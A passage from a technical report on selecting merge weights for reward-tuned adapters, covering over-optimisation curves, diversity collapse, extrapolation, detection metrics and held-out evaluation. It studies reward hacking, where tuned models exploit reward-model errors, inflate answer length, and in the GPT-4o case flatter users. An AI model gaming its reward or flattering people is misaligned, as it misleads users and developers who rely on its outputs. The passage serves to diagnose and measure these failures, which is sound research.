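Applying these curves to a scaled adapter, with d as a multiple of w, is an inference with some support. At small weights, d is proportional to w. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence, whichever penalty they used to limit it, so how a model reached a given distance seemed to matter little, at least within one training method.

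Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare methods, because a change to the model can raise it without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Scaling an adapter is another method, with its own relation between divergence and reward.

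An early checkpoint and a scaled adapter can also contain different changes. Suppose training first teaches the model to compose better pictures and later to add the fine background texture that the reward model overrates. A checkpoint from halfway through has the better composition without the texture, while the finished adapter at w = 0.5 has half of each change. If training happens in such phases, the scaled adapter will do worse than the early checkpoint at a similar distance. If the useful and harmful changes develop together, the two should be similar.

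Clark and colleagues compared scaling the adapter with early stopping and KL penalties, and found that scaling worked best against overfitting to the reward. This finding comes from their own image experiments, so it may not hold for other models. The curves suggest that a peak may exist and that the region around it is fairly flat, but they don't show which value of w to use for a particular adapter.

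### Scaling as a penalty

Jena and colleagues give a theoretical reason for scaling the adapter. They prove that, under certain assumptions, scaling it gives the same result as training with an added penalty for moving away from the base model.

Let the loss be the negative of the average training reward, and suppose that training reached a local minimum of it at w = 1. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so close by the loss depends on the square of the distance:

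loss(w) ≈ loss(1) + h (1 − w)²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Now add a penalty of strength c that is zero at the base model and has the same curvature:

loss(1) + h (1 − w)² + c h w²

The slope of this total is −2h (1 − w) + 2c h w. Setting it to zero and dividing by 2h gives 1 − w = c w, and therefore

w = 1 / (1 + c)

Jena and colleagues carry out the same steps for all the weights together. With θ0 for the base model's weights, θ1 for the trained model's, and H for the matrix of curvatures (the Hessian), they set

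H (θ − θ1) + c H (θ − θ0) = 0

and the solution is θ = θ0 + (θ1 − θ0)/(1 + c). The whole learned change shrinks by one common factor. A penalty of strength 1 corresponds to w = 0.5, a strength of 3 to w = 0.25, and the weight of 0.7 in Alibaba PAI's example code to a strength of 0.43.

This gives an interpretation of w, but no way to choose it. Every weight between 0 and 1 is optimal for some value of c, and the loss in the proof contains the training reward, with all its errors. The proof doesn't show that any particular c improves true quality.

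Jena and colleagues also state the result for a plain squared distance between the weights, but their proof uses a distance that penalises movement more in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With the plain squared distance, a direction with curvature h keeps the fraction h/(h + c) of its change. At c = 1, a direction with curvature 9 keeps 90 per cent of its change and one with curvature 1 keeps 50 per cent. A single merge weight scales every direction by the same fraction, so it matches the plain penalty only under the stronger assumption that all the curvatures are equal.

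The convexity assumption is a smaller problem. Jena and colleagues assume that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, but it can still be flat in some. Moving in a flat direction changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so many other solutions do as well as the scaled adapter. The approximation also describes the loss near the trained model, and w = 0.2 may be far from it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that training reached a minimum. Jena and colleagues themselves prove that pursuing the reward without any limit leads to a model with a single output per prompt, so developers have good reason to stop earlier. When Alibaba PAI trained its video adapters, the reward was still climbing after the videos had stopped improving. If a developer stops at such a point, the loss still has a downward slope at w = 1. Calling the size of that slope g, the loss near the trained model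 becomes

loss(w) ≈ loss(1) − g (w − 1) + h (w − 1)²

and the same calculation with the penalty gives

w = (1 + g/(2h)) / (1 + c)

If g/(2h) is 0.5, a penalty of strength 1 corresponds to w = 0.75 instead of 0.5. With no penalty, the best weight for the training reward is 1.5. For an adapter stopped early, each penalty strength therefore corresponds to a higher merge weight than Jena and colleagues' result gives.

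A developer can roughly check whether training reached a minimum by measuring the training reward at w = 0, 0.5 and 1. If it did and the loss is a parabola, half the weight should keep 75 per cent of the full reward gain. If the reward was still rising in a straight line, half the weight should keep about 50 per cent. Values well outside that range suggest that a parabola describes this adapter poorly. This is the only part of a sweep where training reward is the right score, because the check is about the training rather than output quality.

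### Smooth averages and uneven single outputs

Clark and colleagues provide the most direct look at scaled reward adapters. They tuned image generators for human preference scores, multiplied the adapter by different numbers, and showed the resulting pictures side by side. As the multiplier rises, the pictures change gradually from the base model's style to the tuned one, in content as well as in colour and detail. They describe the transition as smooth.

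These are only a few example pictures, with no scores at the intermediate merge weights, so they can't show whether reward or quality also changes smoothly. They do rule out the worry that parameters halfway between two working models might produce noise. Researchers have often found that performance stays good along the straight line between models fine-tuned from the same starting point, a property called linear mode connectivity. This has been observed in many networks but not proven in general, so each new adapter still needs checking.

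In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) use this property in language models. They first train several copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each with a KL penalty that ties it to a running average of its own weights. They then merge the copies and interpolate between the original weights and the merged ones, with η as the merge weight. As η falls from 1 to 0, both the reward and the KL divergence fall, and the intermediate models form a trade-off curve between the two. In tests on Google's Gemma 7B, this curve offers more reward at the same KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning reaches during training.

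Interpolation alone doesn't explain that result. The merged model also benefits from several training runs and from the moving penalty, which is also why the method takes a lot of compute. Ramé and colleagues plot a reward model's score, so their curve could keep rising towards η = 1 while true quality falls. Still, the result shows that intermediate weights can give useful models at full scale. Ramé and colleagues start another round of training from one of these models, and that round improves on it.

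The low-KL end of such a curve tends to give more reward gain per unit of KL divergence. By the small-weight rule, a model in the straight-line range keeps half of the reward gain at half the weight, with a quarter of the KL divergence. If the reward flattens out towards w = 1, the model keeps more than half of the gain.

Single outputs can change abruptly even when the average changes smoothly. A language model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer until a small change in w makes a different token the most probable. Everything after that token can then be different. In a diffusion model, each sampling step works on the result of the previous one, so a slight change early on can grow into a different composition. Clark and colleagues found that their adapters affect the whole sampling process, including its early steps, even though training passed the gradient through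 only the last step.

Gao and colleagues give an example of how erratic the gold score can be on a single prompt. They asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used the reward model to pick from larger and larger sets of answers. With 10 candidates, the pick was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a higher training reward but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The training reward of the chosen answer never fell, while the gold score rose and fell. Only the average over many questions followed the smooth curves.

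The same caution applies to merge weights. Someone who compares three weights on one prompt and one random seed may be seeing such a jump. An adapter may also seem to do nothing over part of the range and then suddenly change the output, particularly if the sampler always picks the most probable token. The small-weight rule and the fitted curves describe averages over many prompts and seeds.

### Weights above 1

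If training stopped before the peak, the best weight lies beyond the trained model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this on language models with a method that they call ExPO. It takes the weights θ0 of a model before preference training and the weights θ1 afterwards, and continues along the line between them:

θ2 = θ1 + alpha (θ1 − θ0)

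This alpha is the extra distance past the trained model, so w = 1 + alpha. An alpha of 0.3 means a merge weight of 1.3.

Zheng and colleagues give a simple argument for raising the weight above 1. When the weight increases from 1 by a small amount alpha, quality changes by about alpha times its slope at the trained model, measured along the learned change. If quality is still rising at w = 1, a slightly larger weight must improve it. They expect this to be common because many training methods use a KL penalty to hold the model close to its starting point, and because the reward signal reaches the model only indirectly, through the text it generates. The argument requires true quality to be rising at w = 1, which a rising training reward doesn't guarantee.

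They applied the method to twelve public language models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried alphas of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which correspond to merge weights from 1.1 to 1.5. A reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve scored the outputs on a separate set of prompts, and they kept the alpha with the highest average score. They then tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers against a GPT-4 baseline's, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

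Extrapolation improved all twelve models on both tests. On AlpacaEval the win rate rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. But the GPT-4 judge tends to score longer answers higher, and the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this, rose by only 2.1 points, so about half of the AlpacaEval gain came from length. InternLM2-20B had the largest gain in plain win rate, from 36.1 to 46.2 per cent, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 24.9 to 27.2 per cent. MT-Bench scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.66.

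Zheng and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment how much the result depends on the training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model by DPO on different shares of one preference dataset, then extrapolated each version. The model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7 per cent before any preference training.

| Share of preference data | Win rate at w = 1 | Win rate after extrapolation |
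|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The extrapolated model trained on a fifth of the data beat the model trained on all of it. Evidently, an undertrained adapter can learn a good direction but not move far enough along it. The gain was smaller with 5 per cent of the data, probably because so few examples gave a less accurate direction.

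More training did not steadily improve the direction either. The version trained on 40 per cent of the data gained only 2 points, and even a very small alpha made its answers much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut, since the preferred answers in the dataset were longer on average (319 tokens against 277). A larger weight amplifies everything in the update, including anything the model learned by mistake. Raising the learning rate or training for more epochs improved the model somewhat at w = 1 but made its best extrapolated version worse than with the default settings.

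Whether extrapolation works also depends on the pair of models. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated between two models with different base models, the result easily collapsed. Extrapolating from a base model to its instruction-tuned version also gave worse results, probably because instruction tuning does not aim at human preference. Two separately trained versions from the same family gave no benefit, since moving from one towards the other does not necessarily improve outputs.

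The experiments covered fully merged language models, many of them trained with methods that limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Adapters for image generators, trained by passing the reward model's gradient straight back, often have no such limit. They are more likely to be past the peak already, in which case any weight above 1 moves them further from it. A developer who suspects undertraining can add 1.1 and 1.25 to a sweep with little extra compute, and should check whether any improvement remains after correcting for text length or added detail in images.

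## Signs that the weight is too high

When the weight is past the peak, the training reward may still be rising, so the developer has to look for damage in the outputs. The signs depend on the medium and on what the reward model fails to measure. Most are visible only by comparison, so every measurement needs the same prompts and random seeds at each weight, with w = 0 as the reference.

### Near-identical images

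The best-known sign in image models is a loss of diversity. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts naming 45 common animals, to raise its images' scores from an aesthetic classifier. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring images. Jena and colleagues found the same loss of diversity in a larger model, SDXL, after training on PickScore. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the base model varied the pose and background from seed to seed, and the tuned model no longer did. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "preference mode collapse" and introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench.

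Nobody can see this in a single image. In their user study, Jena and colleagues therefore showed people nine images per model for the same prompt. A cheaper check is to generate several images from one prompt with different seeds and compute

similarity = average of cos(f(x_i), f(x_j)) over all pairs of images

where f(x) is the vector that an image encoder assigns to image x. Eight images give 28 pairs. Since PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP, a different encoder is less likely to share their blind spots.

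If the similarity between images rises with w, variety is shrinking, though some of that loss may be welcome. For example, if the base model draws a malformed animal in one picture out of five, an adapter that removes those failures also makes the set more uniform. The developer has to check which kinds of images have disappeared to tell whether the loss is a problem.

### Too much detail, or too little

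Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 generally made images more colourful and less photorealistic. Average saturation and the share of pixels at the limit of their colour range are both easy to compute. Excess detail stands out most on prompts that ask for something plain. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse*, for example, a minimalism prompt produced an oily, over-rendered picture.

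The amount an image changes under JPEG compression is a rough measure of its detail. Clark and colleagues trained one adapter to minimize this change, and its images had plain backgrounds and simple subjects. They trained another to maximize it, and when they pushed the training too far, strong texture crowded out the content and an octopus had more than eight arms. A developer can track the same quantity, the squared difference between an image and its compressed version, on prompts for simple drawings. If it rises steeply with w, the adapter is adding unrequested detail.

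Other rewards have the opposite effect. *GRPO-Guard* covers image generators trained with GRPO-type methods on three rewards: PickScore, text legibility, and GenEval, which checks the number, colour and position of objects. In the over-optimised model, the early sampling steps already show only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, without the surroundings. The late steps leave noise and artefacts instead of refining the picture. The background may disappear because including one doesn't increase a reward based only on objects or lettering. PickScore caused relatively little damage in these experiments.

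### Neglected prompts

A model can also stop following the prompt. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic score with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method, without a KL penalty. After 250 rounds on 45 animal names, the model ignored the names and made similar images for all of them. The aesthetic score depends only on the image, so ignoring the prompt did not lower it. When this happens, the similarity between images for *different* prompts rises too, and a developer can measure it with the same formula.

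The usual measure of prompt following is the CLIP similarity between prompt and image. Jena and colleagues found that their tuned models consistently scored below the base model on it. One reason was that the tuned images looked more like cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photo. But Clark and colleagues found that their tuned model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model did so less than half the time. An average over all prompts can hide such opposite changes, so it helps to break the score down by type of prompt.

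CLIP similarity can also be exploited. When Clark and colleagues used it as the training reward, the score rose but image quality eventually fell. Checks of object counts, colours and positions, like those in GenEval, are harder to pass by changing the style, if the adapter was not trained on them.

Bad images can come from failed training as well as from over-optimisation. When Deng and colleagues ran DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, it produced irrelevant pictures and even pure noise, but the training reward also fell. The average HPSv2 score on training prompts was 0.2464, against 0.2685 for the base model, so the training had failed. If an adapter gives ugly images and a low training reward, the developer should first suspect the training run or the merge, because lowering w would only hide the fault.

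### Less motion in video

Image reward models score a video one frame at a time, so they cannot measure the quality of motion or consistency between frames, and they did not penalise the loss of motion that Alibaba PAI found in its tuned videos. Computing the reward from the first frame alone reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. A plausible explanation is that the same weights generate every frame, so a change that makes the first frame sharper and better composed also affects the later ones. Alibaba PAI publishes no motion measurements, so it is unknown how much motion was lost.

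Optical flow gives a simple motion score. An algorithm estimates how far each pixel moves between neighbouring frames, and the developer averages the distances over the video. The test prompts should describe movement. Alibaba PAI's examples include a monkey swinging from branch to branch and a dog running through a field. A moving camera or a flickering background also raises the score, so a person should watch at least some of the videos.

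Alibaba PAI compares the background artefacts in its videos to adversarial patches, patterns made to fool an image classifier. One way to look for them is to blur the background and score the frames again. If the training reward drops much further for the tuned model than for the base model, some of the tuned model's reward probably came from the background.

### Length, flattery and stock phrases in text

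Length is the easiest sign to measure in language models, and the extrapolation experiments by Zheng and colleagues showed how much it can inflate a plain win rate. To control for length, AlpacaEval fits a statistical model of the judge's choices with the difference in length as an input, then predicts how often the language model would win if both answers were equally long. If the plain win rate rises with w while the length-controlled rate stays flat, the extra weight is mostly making the answers longer.

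Flattery is harder to catch, because the people who rate the answers may enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after users complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in offline evaluations and early user tests, but OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery before release. A simple test is to ask factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives up a correct answer to agree. That rate should not rise with w.

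Lambert's 2026 textbook also lists stock phrases, repetition, hedging and excessive apologies among the common signs. One way to measure repetition is to divide the number of distinct three-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of three-word sequences. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the excerpts compared should be the same length. Counting the most common opening sentences can reveal answers that are each varied but all begin the same way.

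### Comparing spread instead of style

Several standard diversity measures compare a model's images with a reference set, here the base model's images. In reward tuning, these measures also penalise the change the developer wanted.

The Fréchet distance is the most common. An image classifier turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. With μ for the average of the features in each set and Σ for their covariance matrix,

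Fréchet distance = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1 Σ2)^½)

For a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If every image becomes warmer and more painterly, the averages move and the distance grows, even if the images are as varied as before.

Recall against the base model measures how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. Each tuned image is the centre of a sphere in feature space that reaches its tenth-nearest neighbour among the tuned images (Jena and colleagues use ten, but other numbers are possible). Recall is the share of base images that fall inside at least one sphere. A collapsed model has low recall because its spheres are tiny, but a change of style can also lower recall by moving the spheres away from the base images.

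Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance that compares only the spread. They compute the eigenvalues λ of each covariance matrix, which are the variances along the set's main directions of variation, and pair them up in order of size:

spectral distance = sum of (λ1 − λ2)² over all the pairs

The formula uses neither the averages nor the directions. In the invented example below, the base model's images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on a single feature. One adapter changes the style but keeps the variety, and the other removes most of the variety without changing the style.

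| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New style, same variety | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Same style, little variety | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 14.1 |

The Fréchet distance gives the collapsed model a better score than the restyled one, and the spectral distance does the opposite. A second version of the spectral distance compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so halving the variance in a direction counts equally whether that variance was large or small.

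Because the spectral distance ignores direction, it can fail to detect a change in what varies between images. Suppose the base model's images vary a lot in pose and little in colour, while the tuned model's vary a lot in colour and little in pose. If the variances match, the spectral distance is zero, although most people would miss the variety in pose. Recall would probably detect the change, so the two measures work best together.

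Pooling images from different prompts can also hide a lack of variety. Jena and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts. If all 2,000 images are pooled, differences between prompts add to the spread, so a model that makes one fixed picture per prompt can still appear varied. Computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging is safer. Fifty images give at most 49 eigenvalues above zero, so the logarithmic version has to leave out the zero eigenvalues.

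### Is the reward model to blame?

Researchers disagree about why tuned models collapse. Clark and colleagues blame rewards that fail to capture what people want, a flaw that efficient training exploits. Jena and colleagues reply that maximising the average reward causes collapse whatever the reward is.

For one prompt, let r* be the highest reward that any output can get. The average reward cannot exceed r*, and it reaches r* only if every output with a lower reward has probability zero. If only one output scores r*, the model with the highest average reward always produces that output. Jena and colleagues derive this for continuous images with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint (here, that the probabilities add up to one). Any mixture of outputs that tie for the top score is equally good, so Jena and colleagues also assume that the reward has no flat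 region at its maximum.

Suppose the base model produces three images equally often, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Without a penalty, the optimum is to produce the first image every time, although few people would care about the difference between 1.0 and 0.9. Deng and colleagues show that, for diffusion models, the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β is the base model's distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. The three images then make up 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the output at β = 0.1, and 40, 36 and 24 per cent at β = 1.

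The proof therefore covers a model that can represent any distribution and is trained to the optimum without a penalty. A real adapter has a low rank and trains for a limited number of steps, so it may never reach the optimum. Jena and colleagues still saw a substantial loss of diversity with LoRA. They also say the proof covers DPO, which seems too broad because the usual DPO objective contains a KL penalty.

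The dispute is partly about what "reward hacking" means. Jena and colleagues use the term for producing only a small subset of images, while this report uses it for exploiting errors in the reward. With a perfect reward model, unrestricted training would still end in a single image per prompt, but it would be the best image, so variety would fall and quality would not. Lost variety therefore doesn't explain oily textures, extra arms and background patches, but errors in the reward model can. The two claims are compatible as long as one is about lost variety and the other is about lost quality.

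They do disagree about how to prevent collapse. If Jena and colleagues are right, no improvement to a reward model that scores images one at a time will prevent it. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95 per cent of the aesthetic classifier during training, hoping that a less predictable score would be harder to exploit, but the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that the average over all these random versions is just another fixed reward, so the proof still applies.

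Clark and colleagues also added a reward for differences between images in the same training batch. The proof doesn't cover this reward because it depends on several images at once. A large weight on the new term increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures, so a reward for variety can have errors too. One could also call any reward that doesn't measure variety deficient, in which case Clark and colleagues' diagnosis also covers collapse.

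*GRPO-Guard* identifies the training algorithm as another possible cause of the damage. GRPO-type methods are supposed to cut off an update once it has made a high-scoring output much more probable than before. In the flow-based generators that *GRPO-Guard* examines, a bias in the calculation kept this limit from ever taking effect, so excessive updates went through at every sampling step. Human judges compared 100 pairs of images per task and clearly preferred the results with a corrected limit, for both image quality and overall quality. Both versions used the same rewards, so some of the damage evidently came from the way the model was trained.

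### Sharp rewards

If errors in the reward model cause the loss of quality, it would help to know where those errors lie. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suspect that they lie where the reward is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image moves the score a lot. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers exploit the same weakness: a change too small to see can flip the classifier's answer. Kim and Sim define

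sharpness = average of [ r(x) − lowest reward within distance ρ of x ]

and estimate the lowest reward by taking one step of length ρ from the image in the direction that reduces the score fastest. For small ρ, the result is roughly ρ times the steepness of the reward at that image.

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness throughout training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. They describe these as correlations with human preference, but both scores come from reward models that approximate human judgments. Sharpness and quality may also both have changed with the number of training steps, which could produce a strong correlation without one causing the other.

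Their remedy is to train on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of the image and of the generator's parameters, instead of the reward at a single point. A gain then counts only if it holds under small changes to both. They tested this with several training methods, and the table shows its effect on two of them, Clark and colleagues' best variant (DRaFT-LV) and AlignProp, which passes the gradient back through a random number of sampling steps. All the models trained on HPSv2, and the prompts come from its test set.

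| Model | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with remedy | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with remedy | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary AlignProp shows a possible warning sign: HPS v2.1, the training reward, rises while PickScore falls below the base model's. But ImageReward also rises, so the two scores not used in training give conflicting evidence about whether the images got worse. With the remedy, all three scores improve. HPS v2.1 improves most, which suggests that the remedy made training more effective in general as well as reducing exploitation. The training method also matters a great deal. ReFL, another gradient method, reached a PickScore of 21.96 without any remedy.

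Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images, but they say the study is too small for firm conclusions. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For example, the ImageReward score for the training method DRTune with the remedy is 1.452 in the main table but 0.903 in the text.

A developer could compute sharpness at each merge weight, since computing it requires only the reward model and its gradient. But Kim and Sim did not test scaled adapters, so a rise in sharpness with w would be a reason to inspect the images, not proof that the weight is too high.

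### What a lower weight can repair

Lowering w weakens both the benefits and the flaws of the update. Near the base model, each effect is roughly proportional to w. If an adapter in this range raises an image-quality score by 10 points and cuts motion by 40 per cent, halving its weight would give about 5 points and a 20 per cent cut. The loss of motion per point gained stays about the same because w scales both effects.

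A lower weight helps when the harm grows faster than the benefit as the weight rises. For example, a little extra saturation may please people, but three times as much may look garish. Similarly, a faint background pattern may be invisible below a certain strength. By lowering the weight in these cases, the developer can keep much of the improvement and remove most of the damage.

Collapse is also reversible in principle, since setting w = 0 restores the base model's full variety. It is less certain how much variety returns at a useful weight. Jena and colleagues varied the merge weight of adapters trained on PickScore and compared the results with output mixing. Scaling the adapter was competitive on Fréchet distance, but it had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially for SDXL. Being close to the base model on average therefore did not guarantee the same variety.

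Lowering the weight also brings back some of the base model's faults. If an adapter corrected malformed hands but oversaturated the colours, a lower weight will reduce the oversaturation but bring back some of the malformed hands. If motion already drops at the lowest weight that visibly improves the frames, no value of w will give both good frames and full motion.

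## Choosing the weight by held-out evaluation

The rules for choosing the merge weight should be written down before the first result comes in, because with six weights and several measures, it is easy to justify almost any choice afterwards.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that played no part in training the adapter, one for selection and one for the final test.
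2. Fix the main measure, the floors (lowest acceptable values) for diversity and prompt-following, and the rule for near-ties.
3. Generate outputs at a coarse grid of weights, with the same seeds at every weight.
4. Drop the weights that fall below a floor, and compare the others with the base model.
5. Add weights around the best one, if the evaluation is large enough to tell them apart.
6. Apply the rule, test the chosen weight once on the final-test prompts, and report that result.

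### Splitting the prompts

Both groups need the same mix of prompts that the model gets in real use, including plain drawings, several objects at once, or movement if users ask for them. Removing exact duplicates between the groups is not enough, because "a dog on a beach" and "a dog at the seaside" test nearly the same thing. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, dropped 49 radiology reports from their test set because they had used other reports on the same patients to fit their models.

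The number of prompts determines how small a difference the evaluation can detect. If a share p of n prompts is won by the merged model, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √( p (1 − p) / n )

A win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points with 100 prompts, 2.5 points with 400 and 1.25 points with 1,600. Four images from one prompt give less information than images from four different prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Much smaller sets can work when the measure is less noisy than a vote. For example, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) selects merge coefficients by their loss on 20 validation examples, whereas a win rate from 20 prompts would have a standard error of 11 points.

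### Seeds and grid

With the same starting noise, images at neighbouring weights often share a composition, so a judge mostly sees the effect of the weight. The statistical benefit comes from the last term in

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

where a and b are the scores at two weights. Prompts that are hard at one weight are usually hard at the next, which makes the covariance positive and the difference more precise. In language models the seed helps less, because the answers soon diverge, and most of the gain comes from using the same prompts.

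The sampler, the number of steps, the number format and the hardware should also stay fixed. In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, Yu and Choi (2025) evaluated the same language-model checkpoint twice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The checkpoint scored 30.25 per cent in one run and 31.84 per cent in the other, a gap they attributed to different graphics cards.

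A reasonable first grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. If the best score is at either end of the grid, the peak may lie outside it. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026), which merges several models at a common scale, starts from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 and extends the grid whenever the best score is at an endpoint. For one merging method, 23 runs ended at the upper limit of 4.0, so the best scale in those runs may be higher. With a reward-tuned adapter, the floors will usually end the search at a much lower weight.

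### The main measure and the floors

The main measure should match the purpose of the tuning as closely as possible. For most reward-tuned adapters, that is the win rate over the base model, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the merged model's output, counting a tie as half a win. An average reward score is easier to compute but easier to exploit, which is why *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses pairwise comparisons as its training signal.

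A merge-weight sweep needs separate scores for different qualities, because no single score covers them all. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators. Even that model does not explicitly check whether an image follows its prompt, so the training recipe adds separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions. In a merge-weight sweep, a developer might require the merged model to keep at least 75 per cent of the base model's diversity, and allow the share of prompts with the right objects and colours to fall by no more than 2 percentage points.

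The right diversity floor depends on the product. A tool that shows four images per prompt needs variety more than one that shows a single image. A floor also separates nearly identical scores, so if it is set at 75, 74.9 fails and 75.1 passes. A weighted sum of win rate and diversity avoids this cutoff, but it requires deciding in advance how many points of diversity one point of win rate is worth, which few people can do.

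### People, reward models and general models as judges

The judge can be a person, a reward model not used in training, or a general model that can read both the prompt and the output. The table assumes 400 prompts and five weights above zero.

| Judge | Work required | Known biases |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 comparisons, or about 17 hours at 30 seconds each | Differences in taste; a liking for the most distinctive image |
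| Reward model not used in training | 2,400 scores, including the base model's | Saturation, contrast and strong guidance; missed malformations |
| General model | 4,000 queries, with each pair in both orders | Order of presentation; text length; overall scores that miss specific errors |

Human judgment is the reference, because the adapter is supposed to please people. *SCALE* (2026) describes a typical small study in which 20 participants each compared 15 pairs of images. They didn't know which model had made which image, the sides were in random order, and they could choose a tie. This gives 300 votes, but if all participants see the same 15 pairs, the votes provide little evidence about other prompts. It is therefore better to spread the votes over as many prompts as possible.

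Showing two images at a time also avoids a bias toward distinctive images. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), annotators saw six images for each prompt and picked up to three, and they tended to choose the most distinctive image over the one that best matched the prompt. In a merge-weight sweep, the highest weight will often produce the most distinctive image.

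Reward models cost almost nothing to run, but they share the same biases. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise their scores through brightness, contrast and saturation without following the prompt. General models cost more per comparison, but a developer can ask them specific questions, which makes them useful for checking the prompt-following floor.

### When two reward models make the same mistake

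A second reward model can overrate the same images as the first if it was trained on similar votes or started from the same pretrained network.

The earlier invented example shows how this moves the peak. True quality there was 3w − 2.25w², with its peak at 0.67. Suppose that the training reward rises in a straight line, 3w. Its error at weight w is then 2.25w². If a second reward model shares a fraction c of that error, its score is

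3w − 2.25 (1 − c) w²

which peaks at w = 0.67/(1 − c). With no shared error the second model gives the right answer. With a quarter of the error in common, its peak moves to 0.89, and with a third it moves to 1.0, the trained model itself. At a half, the peak is at 1.33. A fairly modest overlap is therefore enough to hide the over-optimisation completely.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for such common errors. They collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a structural fault such as a duplicated limb or a distorted tennis racket, and counted how often each reward model scored the clean one higher. With ties counted as half, HPSv2 reached 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. An aesthetic score built on CLIP reached 42 per cent and ImageReward reached 68 per cent. UnifiedReward,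 which uses a multimodal language model, reached 65 per cent, with 92 ties. A detector that Hong and colleagues had tuned for this kind of fault reached 80 per cent.

ImageReward is built on BLIP, a different vision-language network from the CLIP behind HPSv2 and PickScore. Changing the backbone may help, judging by its higher accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that HPSv2 and ImageReward both strongly favour images made with a large guidance scale, a sampler setting that pushes images harder towards the prompt. Since their backbones differ, the shared bias may come from the kind of images and votes they were trained on.

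Scores from two models with the same backbone do not always rise together either. When Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2, the CLIP-based aesthetic score also rose and measures of object placement fell, but PickScore did not rise consistently. The overlap has to be measured case by case, ideally against human choices on the adapter's own images.

Averaging several reward models removes only the errors that differ between them. If every pair of k models has an error correlation of c, their average keeps a share (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of a single model's error variance. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 keep 60 per cent, and adding more models never brings this below 50 per cent. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) combines reward models by their average ranking of the images, which at least removes the problem of different scales. It also excludes some reward models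 because they did not give high scores to generators trained on their own preferences. A model that fails this test is clearly unreliable, but passing it proves little about how well a model agrees with people.

### How well automatic judges track people

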